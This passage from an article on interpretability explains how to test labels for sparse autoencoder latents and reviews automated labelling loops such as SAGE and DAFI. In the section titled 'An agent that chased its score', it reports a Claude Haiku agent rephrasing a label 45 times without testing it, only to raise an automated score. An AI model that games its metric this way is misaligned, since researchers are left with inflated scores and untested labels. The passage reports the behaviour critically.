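If a label fits one token in 10,000 and the latent fires on one token in 2,000, the label explains at most 20% of the firings. At least 80% occur on tokens the label doesn't fit, no matter how many hand-written prompts gave the expected result.

The tester gets $f$ by running the model and the SAE over a corpus. For a name or a fixed phrase, a text search gives a good estimate of $h$. For a label like "inner conflict", someone has to read a random sample and mark the cases. A rough estimate can be enough. If the true $h$ in the example were twice the estimate, the label would still explain at most 40% of the firings.

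A latent may fire on every word of an apology that the tester counts once, so the tester can instead compare the share of passages that contain an apology with the share in which the latent fires at least once. The result also depends on the firing threshold. With a threshold of 10% of its maximum activation, the same latent may fire on only one token in 12,000, and the check would then give no evidence against the label. Passing the check is weak evidence for the label, because a latent for expressions of thanks could fire as often as apologies occur.

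When the check fails, random negative tests are still a poor way to find what the label leaves out. In the example, only about one in 2,500 tokens the label doesn't cover activates the latent. Klayman and Ha describe a better method, the positive target test, which starts from a case known to have the property and checks whether the hypothesis covers it. For a latent, this means randomly sampling texts on which it fires and checking each against the label. At least 80% of them would contradict the label.

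Wason's students knew only one example that fit the rule, 2, 4, 6, and had to guess others, whereas someone testing a latent can look up thousands of inputs on which it fires. Checking the top-activating examples is also a positive target test, but the label was written to fit those examples, so they can't contradict it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent at lower activations

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar argument about the well-known Golden Gate Bridge latent. Its author estimates that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10% of the latent's activations, and compares such names to calling water "the drowning liquid". The author made this estimate by eye from a published graph, without the underlying data, so the exact figure means little. In the graph, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of the latent's activations for relevance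 to the bridge, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker.

The author thinks this doesn't matter for steering, which sets a latent far above its usual range, where the name fits. It does matter for an alarm that shuts down an AI system whenever its code error latent fires, because the alarm would go off on many texts without errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some errors.

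In Anthropic's original paper, which came out before the post, Templeton and colleagues write that they are "not too concerned" about low relevance among very weak activations. They had found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

A commenter on the post suggests weighting each firing by its activation. Suppose a latent fires 1,000 times, 80 times on references to the bridge with an average activation of 20, and 920 times on other things with an average of 1. The name fits 8% of the firings, but those firings account for 63% of the total activation (1,600 of 2,520). The commenter also notes that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, but still harms them somewhat.

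The two sides mostly disagree about which firings count. The post is right that the name describes a minority of firings, if its estimate is even roughly correct. Templeton and colleagues are right that the largest activations, even if they are a minority, have the most effect on the model's behaviour. How much the name leaves out depends on the strength of the other firings, which could be at 3% or 40% of the maximum. Anthropic could answer this by publishing the share of firings in each band of activation, as the post requests. For any latent, a tester can state the range that a label covers, as in "Golden Gate Bridge, above half of the maximum activation".

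### Several latents that fit one label

A label can describe a latent correctly without distinguishing it from other latents. In McCann's analysis of 722 latents, 101 shared the label "plural nouns". Identifying one latent out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and a label provides about 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among roughly seven latents.

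Automated scores for labels don't detect the problem. Typically, a language model reads the label and some texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. McCann points out that two latents with the same label and the same pattern of firing on the test texts must get the same score. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would show that the label predicts when this latent fires, but the label might predict when the other 100 fire just as well.

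McCann counts latents from two models and many layers, so the figures overstate the difficulty for a tester who works with a single SAE. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 were shared by latents in different layers. But the problem also occurs within one layer. Ten latents from the same place in one model had the label "she", and nine from one place had the label "he".

To measure whether a label separates a latent from similar ones, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For latent $i$, the tester finds the $k$ latents whose firings overlap most with its own, and computes

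$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\Pr\left[J(t_{i}) > J(t_{j})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is a text on which latent $i$ fires and latent $j$ does not, and $t_j$ is the reverse. $J$ is a judge model's estimate, based on the label, of how likely latent $i$ is to fire on a text. If the label fits both latents equally well, the judge does no better than chance and the score is about 0.5. With eight similar latents and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes about 32 times as much compute as the usual score. McCann has not run it. McCann also expects machine-written labels to fit more than one latent even more often than these human-written ones do, but has not measured this.

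Written tests can include the same comparison with little extra computation, because the encoder computes every latent's activation anyway. Suppose a tester compares "She left early" with "He left early", and the activation of the latent labelled "she" falls from 9 to 0. If three other latents also fall from about 8 to 0, the pair supports the same label for all four and doesn't distinguish between them. The tester then needs texts on which only one of the four fires. One latent might turn out to respond to "she" only in fiction.

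Testers can choose which other latents to record by checking which ones fire together with the latent being tested, but this can miss related latents. According to another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, SAEs contain clusters of closely related latents that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts. Such latents rarely fire together, so the tester should also look for latents whose decoder directions are similar to that of the tested latent.

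Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that near-identical decoder directions are more common among the latents that contribute most to the total activation. These latents were also harder to interpret. Recording similar latents is therefore most useful for the latents testers are most likely to care about.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to write down the rival labels, and what each implies for every prompt, before running any tests. An undated *Case Study* of SAE features from the Mechanistic Validity project notes that researchers rarely exclude alternatives, and finds no cases where they stated in advance which results would count against a label. It also argues that a latent's failure to activate on deceptive text could not refute the label "deception", because the latent's activations defined that label. But the label came from a few texts,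 and the latent's response to new ones can contradict it, as happened with the web development label.

Experimental evidence suggests that naming a rival hypothesis helps, though it comes from people guessing number rules. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that most people in such experiments don't consider alternative hypotheses. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenter called sets of numbers that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both.

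A tester can name a rival explanation of the latent and write a separate list of prompts for it. For example, a message of sympathy is a negative test of "apologies" but a positive test of "expressions of regret", and it is much easier to think of when looking for expressions of regret. Inventing rival explanations takes time, and a tester may still fail to think of the right one.

Another safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the label write the prompts. They could take texts on which the latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly, and change each one in whatever way seems interesting. Before measuring the latent's activations on the edited texts, the tester marks which ones the label covers. This needs a second person, and many of the edits won't help distinguish between candidate labels.

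No published study has compared writers who know a latent's label with writers who don't. The nearest evidence is from Tian and colleagues, who found that texts written by GPT-4.1-mini activated the latents less often when the model saw the label as well as the examples. Knowing the label can therefore affect the result, though here it made the test harder to pass. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores a latent without using a label, for example by whether a judge can pick out an intruder placed among texts that activate the latent. This can show that the texts have something in common, but not what it is.

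Sampling the corpus at all activation levels has the strongest support. Klayman and Ha's calculation explains why it should find unexpected firings quickly, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the top examples miss much of what latents do at lower activations. Templeton and colleagues show examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, which the LessWrong post criticizes for hiding how few firings are in the upper intervals. Deciles, which each contain a tenth of the firings, show what the latent usually responds to, while evenly spaced intervals show more of what it responds to strongly. A tester with time for both should use both.

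Twenty texts from each decile make 200 texts to read per latent, and weakly activating texts are often hard to judge. But because the texts are a random sample of the latent's firings, the tester can estimate the label's error rate and put an upper bound on it. If none of the 20 texts from a decile contradicts the label, the label is probably wrong for less than about 14% of the firings in that decile.

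No study backs the advice to publish every prompt tried, but simple arithmetic supports it. If a latent responds as its label implies on only half of all texts, six prompts would all succeed less than 2% of the time, while a tester who tried twelve would get at least six successes 61% of the time. A reader shown only six successes could not tell whether the tester had tried six prompts or twelve.

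Saving the full list of prompts takes almost no effort, although the early ones will look clumsy. A company can have more to lose from disclosing details. Anthropic, for example, left the units off some of its plots because Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model.

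## Language models that write the tests

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 12 million latents that ever fire. If testing one took ten minutes, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to test them all. Researchers have therefore started to use language models for this work.

Labelling latents without testing them is cheap. Paulo and colleagues put it at $200 per million latents, but their language model is shown a set of corpus excerpts once and never tries a text of its own. Parkhamchuk and Payne's LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports $0.39 to $1.70 per latent for a system that writes its own tests, which is 2,000 to 8,500 times as much. At that price, testing 12 million latents would cost between $5 million and $20 million, and testing a dictionary of 16,000 would cost $6,000 to $28,000. This kind of testing therefore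 suits small dictionaries or latents of particular interest.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates labels without using any texts. It inserts a latent's decoder direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. The resulting label still needs to be tested.

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 based on texts that activated them. GPT-4 could also propose texts that might contradict a label, then revise the label after seeing the neuron's activations on those texts.

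### The loop

Newer systems repeat four steps until a label passes or the rounds run out.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Texts that activate the latent, with the activation at each token | One or more labels |
| Write | A label and the results so far | New texts, each with an expected response |
| Measure | The new texts | The latent's activation on each |
| Revise | The label, the texts and the activations | A label to keep, change or drop |

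Suppose the first label is "apologies". The writer produces "I broke your mug, and I am sorry", which activates the latent, and "I broke your mug, and I feel awful", which does not. The label becomes "apologies that use the word sorry", and the writer might next try "The kitchen was in a sorry state".

The language model makes no judgments in the third step, because the activations come from the model under study and its SAE. A loop can still go wrong at the other three steps even if every measurement is correct. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to run a loop of this kind when they looked for exceptions to reasoning labels. They aimed to reject a claim about each latent, whereas most systems aim to produce a better label.

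### SAGE

SAGE (Han et al., EACL 2026 industry track) uses GPT-5 for all four of its roles: explainer, designer, analyzer and reviewer. Each role has its own instructions.

The explainer reads the ten Neuronpedia excerpts that most activate a latent and writes four labels. It is instructed to write labels that a test could contradict, such as "English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words". At least one label must describe what does not activate the latent. SAGE then tests the four labels in parallel, so it can accept more than one if the latent responds to unrelated things.

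In each turn, GPT-5 writes a text that should strongly activate the latent if the label is correct. After the measurement, the analyzer chooses one of four moves:

- **Accept** the label if the activation is strong and matches the prediction.
- **Reject** it if repeated tests fail.
- **Refine** it if the match is partial, which means rewording the label and writing a new text.
- **Refute**, which in spite of its name keeps the label and tries a different text, to find out why the expected response did not occur.

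"Refute" makes sense if the text was bad, but it also means that one contradictory result can't remove a label, while one strong activation may be enough to accept it. When all labels are accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, the reviewer checks that each label has had at least two or three tests and can ask for more. After three reviews, it has to write a final label from whatever it has accepted.

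#### Can't, locks and Amsterdam

SAGE narrowed one latent's label from "n't" contractions to "can't". The latent had not fired on "won't" in the second test or on "don't" in the tenth. It should have fired on both texts under the old label and on neither under the new one, so the results counted against the old label and in favour of the new one. The new label includes the caveat that the latent occasionally fires elsewhere, which is honest but makes the label hard to contradict with a single unexpected firing.

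The lock example is less decisive than it looks. The final label excludes the sentence about the door, as well as "unlock" and "Sherlock" in ordinary prose. Those two words are good near misses for testing the rival label "the letters lock", but Neuronpedia's label was already about synchronisation between threads, the parallel strands of a running program, so it already implied that the latent would not activate on any of these examples. The negative tests supported the old label and made its boundary explicit, whereas the tests of "won't" and "don't" had overturned a label.

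Two more test texts, which nobody has published, would help show what the lock latent represents. One is a line such as `front_door.lock()` in a smart-home program, which is code containing the word "lock" but has nothing to do with threads. The other is a program that starts two threads and never synchronises them, so it involves threading but no lock.

The negative tests were most informative for a latent in Qwen3-4B whose final label has two parts. The first is the common noun "amnesty", but not "Amnesty International". The second is the words "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". The letters "mst" can't fully explain which words fire the latent, because "Amsterdam" and "hamster" contain them too. The difference may come from how the tokenizer splits each word.

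In most of the published examples, the loop replaced a label describing a concept with one describing a word or part of a word. "Terrestrial, land-based contexts" became the token "terrestrial" and its fragments, and "mentions of Java exceptions" became the string "IllegalArgument". Han and colleagues chose these examples, so the examples don't show how common this is.

#### The accuracy figures

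Han and colleagues picked ten latents at random from each of layers 3, 7, 11 and 23 in three models, 120 in all. For Qwen3-4B they used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. They compared SAGE's labels with labels made with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 to write both.

Generative accuracy is the share of new texts, written from the label alone, on which the latent's highest activation exceeds half of its maximum activation in the top ten excerpts. For predictive accuracy, a language model reads the label and predicts the latent's activation at each token of held-out corpus excerpts with high, medium and low activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

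| Model and layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 3 (highest for SAGE) | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 (largest gain) | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 11 (lowest for SAGE) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average of all twelve rows | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

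Each row except the last averages only ten latents, so one latent going from complete failure to complete success raises the row's average by 0.1, and the table has no error bars. The gain in Qwen3-4B's layer 11 could easily be due to chance. The overall direction is clear, since generative accuracy rose in all twelve rows.

Generative accuracy rose much more than predictive accuracy, which in one row didn't rise at all. Han and colleagues take this gap as a sign that their labels have greater "causal validity", but narrower labels would produce the same gap. Generative accuracy consists entirely of positive tests, and a label that is too narrow does well on those. Narrowing a label towards the latent's strongest trigger should therefore raise the score even if the label leaves out other things that fire the latent. The omission can lower predictive accuracy, because the excerpts include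 weaker activations that a narrow label doesn't explain.

The SAGE paper's ablation varies the number of starting labels. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen, so the differences are tiny. Using fifteen labels took 19% more tokens per turn than using five or ten. The paper adopts ten as the default, but its description of the main experiment and its instructions to GPT-5 both give four. It would be more interesting to compare several starting labels with one, since SAGE adds to simple revision by maintaining competing labels. A version without negative tests would show how much those tests contribute.

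### Closer counterexamples

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue, by contrast, that automatic labels tend to be too broad and don't account for latents with several unrelated triggers. To address the breadth problem, they choose negative texts similar to those that activate the latent, so that a label has to distinguish between the two.

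Close negatives are near misses, texts that resemble a latent's activating examples but don't activate it, so they can show that a label is too broad. If a latent fires only on apologies, a message of sympathy would count against the label "expressions of regret", but a random sentence about the weather would not.

The label being revised then has several components instead of one sentence, which suits cases like the amnesty and Darmstadt latent. A tree search explores several revisions, so one bad rewording need not determine the final label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that the structured format and the tree search both improve label quality, and that scoring with close negatives reveals biases in existing methods. The second result matters when reading a published score, because the same label can score well against random texts and poorly against similar ones.

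### An agent that chased its score

Parkhamchuk and Payne built the most varied set of written tests, but it didn't improve their scores. They first checked 50 labels that Delphi, a widely used library that labels latents in a single pass, had written for an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or missed part of what the latent responds to, seven described inputs when the latent was better explained by its effect on the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or far too long.

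The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write positive tests, negative tests, contrasting pairs and texts meant to disprove its current label. In one negative test, it wrote sentences about music videos for a latent that seemed to respond to "video", and concluded that the latent represents recorded evidence. It also corrected a Delphi label that tied a latent to the word "on", when the latent responds to nouns about television. For another latent, it found a paragraph-break pattern that Delphi's label had missed.

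On 27 latents, though, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% and Delphi's 83.8%. Labels from human experts, who could write prompts and steer the model, scored 67.6%. These scores mostly measure how well a language model can use a label to predict which sentences or tokens activate the latent.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the SAE itself sets a ceiling, since some latents have no clean description. But one of their cases suggests that the problem is the scoring. The expert described one latent as firing on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label scored 59% on predicting sentences, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. If the expert was right, the fuller label describes more of the latent's behaviour, so a good scorer should not have penalised it this heavily. They suggest that qualifications confuse the judge.

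An agent that can see such a score will try to raise it. In one run, it tested four theories about a latent in five rounds, then made 45 attempts to rephrase the label without running another test, gaining two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because steering results don't raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the label with the best score beat both Delphi and the agent.

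Another reason to distrust the automated score as a target comes from a comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. In several settings, SAEs trained on models with randomised weights got aggregate scores similar to those for trained models. Running the loop on a randomised model would be a useful control, since it would show how good a score the loop can reach when the model has learned nothing.

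### DAFI

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe the most complete system so far, an agent called DAFI. It writes one description of what fires a latent, another of what the latent promotes in the output, and a third of how the two are connected. For the first, it scores positive and negative tests together. If $P$ is the set of texts that should fire the latent, $B$ the set of near misses that should not, $f_i(x)$ the activation on text $x$ and $\tau$ the threshold, then

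$$\mathrm{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)>\tau], \qquad \mathrm{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)\le\tau]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The Input score is the harmonic mean of the two. A label whose texts fire the latent 90% of the time, but which fails on half its near misses, scores 0.64. One that gets 70% on each scores 0.70.

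If too few positive texts activate the latent, the agent narrows the label to the tokens that did activate it and writes new texts. If too many near misses activate it, the agent adds exclusions to the label and writes harder near misses. The agent has up to ten rounds and stops early if every part passes. The input side passes if it scores at least 0.8 on both Act and Bnd.

On 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's Input score was 91.4% and SAGE's was 78.3%, and the two used a similar number of tokens. A general coding agent, Claude Code, reached 94.0% on 25 latents when it had no budget limit, but used about 17 times as many tokens. The comparison with SAGE somewhat favours DAFI, because DAFI revises its labels using the same kind of score on which the two are compared.

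Retesting also inflates the result. Suppose a label is right about only 60% of its positive texts, and the writer produces ten per round. The chance that at least eight activate the latent is 17% in a single round, but the chance of this happening at least once in ten independent rounds is 84%. These figures don't apply directly to the real system, which has two criteria to meet and changes the label between rounds, but the bias is in the same direction. Liu and colleagues also set the threshold $\tau$ separately for each label, which adds another source of variation. A fair final score needs a fixed threshold and new texts written after the agent has settled on the label.

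DAFI also saves successful repairs as written advice for later latents. After 120 latents, the share of a held-out set that passed all three parts had risen from 58.0% to 92.0%, with most of the gain in the first 20. The agent had already worked with the same scoring rules, so some of the gain may be adaptation to the scorer, as Parkhamchuk and Payne saw. Part of the gain seems to be general, because advice from Gemma raised the Input score on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 75.3% to 80.5%.

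Describing what activates a latent separately from what it promotes was useful, because the two concepts differed for 70.7% of the 215 latents with good descriptions of both. One of these latents activates on tourism and promotes names such as Malibu and Puglia. A tester who checked the label "tourist destinations" with prompts full of resort names would be testing what activates the latent, but the label describes what it promotes.

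### A writer with the labeller's assumptions

When one model proposes the label and writes the tests, a gap in its understanding of the concept affects both. Suppose the top-activating examples are all business apologies, and the model labels the latent "apologies from companies". It will probably write letters about late parcels as positive tests and thank-you letters as near misses. These tests can all give the expected results even if the latent also fires on a child apologising to a friend. SAGE has this problem, since its four roles all use GPT-5 and so aren't independent testers.

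A second model can check either the test texts or the judgments. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for writing and judging, then had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the judgments about outputs and about the connection between input and output. The two models agreed on 87.1% and 80.4% of pass decisions, respectively. Two researchers who could not see the scores also rated 40 latents and largely agreed with the system. These comparisons check only the judging. To check the writing, the tester would need to have the second model write its own test texts from the finished label, then compare how often the two sets come out as expected.

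It also helps to show the model that writes the tests actual texts, not just the latent's label. Tian and colleagues withheld the label and showed their model only activating texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne added texts from all levels of activation, random texts, and texts similar to the activating ones, because an agent that saw only the top examples focused too narrowly on patterns that hold only in those examples.

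DAFI can find single tokens that activate a latent without relying on a writer to think of them. It puts every token of the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and lists the tokens that activate the latent most. Labels that started from this list scored 72.7% before revision and 88.5% after it, compared with 82.1% and 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples. In some cases the list contained activating tokens that the available corpus examples lacked. The method can't find what activates a latent that needs a whole sentence, and a two-token text is unlike most of what an SAE trains on.

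None of these checks shows whether a loop can correct a wrong initial label. An experimenter could test this directly by giving the loop a label known to be wrong, such as "apologies from companies" for a latent that fires on every apology, and counting how often it finds the mistake. If it usually accepts the planted label, its acceptance of other labels is weak evidence that they are correct.

### Generated texts that lack the concept

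The language model can also fail at the simpler task of writing text that fits the label. Asked for an apology, it might write "We regret to inform you that your application was unsuccessful", which expresses regret but accepts no responsibility. If the latent doesn't activate on that sentence, it will seem to have missed an apology. A near miss can also contain the concept it should lack, as some of Gemini's supposedly reasoning-free texts did.

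Such an error makes a good label look worse in a single test, and in a loop it can also change the label. The agent sees that the latent didn't fire on the rejection letter, narrows "apologies" to "apologies that use the word sorry", and from then on writes apologies with "sorry" in them. These all activate the latent, so later tests don't reveal the mistake. SAGE's "refute" move gives some protection because it tries another text before giving up the label.

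People can check the texts without seeing the activations, as Tian and colleagues' annotators did. They need to check successes as well as failures, because discarding bad texts only from those that didn't activate the latent raises the success rate. Bad texts that happened to activate it stay in.

Suppose 20 of 100 generated apologies are not actually apologies, and the latent fires on 72 of the 80 real ones and 6 of the other 20. The raw firing rate is 78%. Removing all 20 bad texts gives 72 out of 80, or 90%. Removing only the 14 bad texts where the latent did not fire gives 78 out of 86, or 91%, and counts the six firings on bad texts as firings on apologies. This hides the best evidence in the set that the label is too narrow.

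Checking every text by hand would use up much of the time that automation saves. People can estimate how many texts are faulty from a random sample. A second language model that has not seen the label can sort the rest into faulty and sound, if people have measured how often its judgments match theirs. A person should still read the texts that led to a change of label, and there are usually only a few of these per latent.
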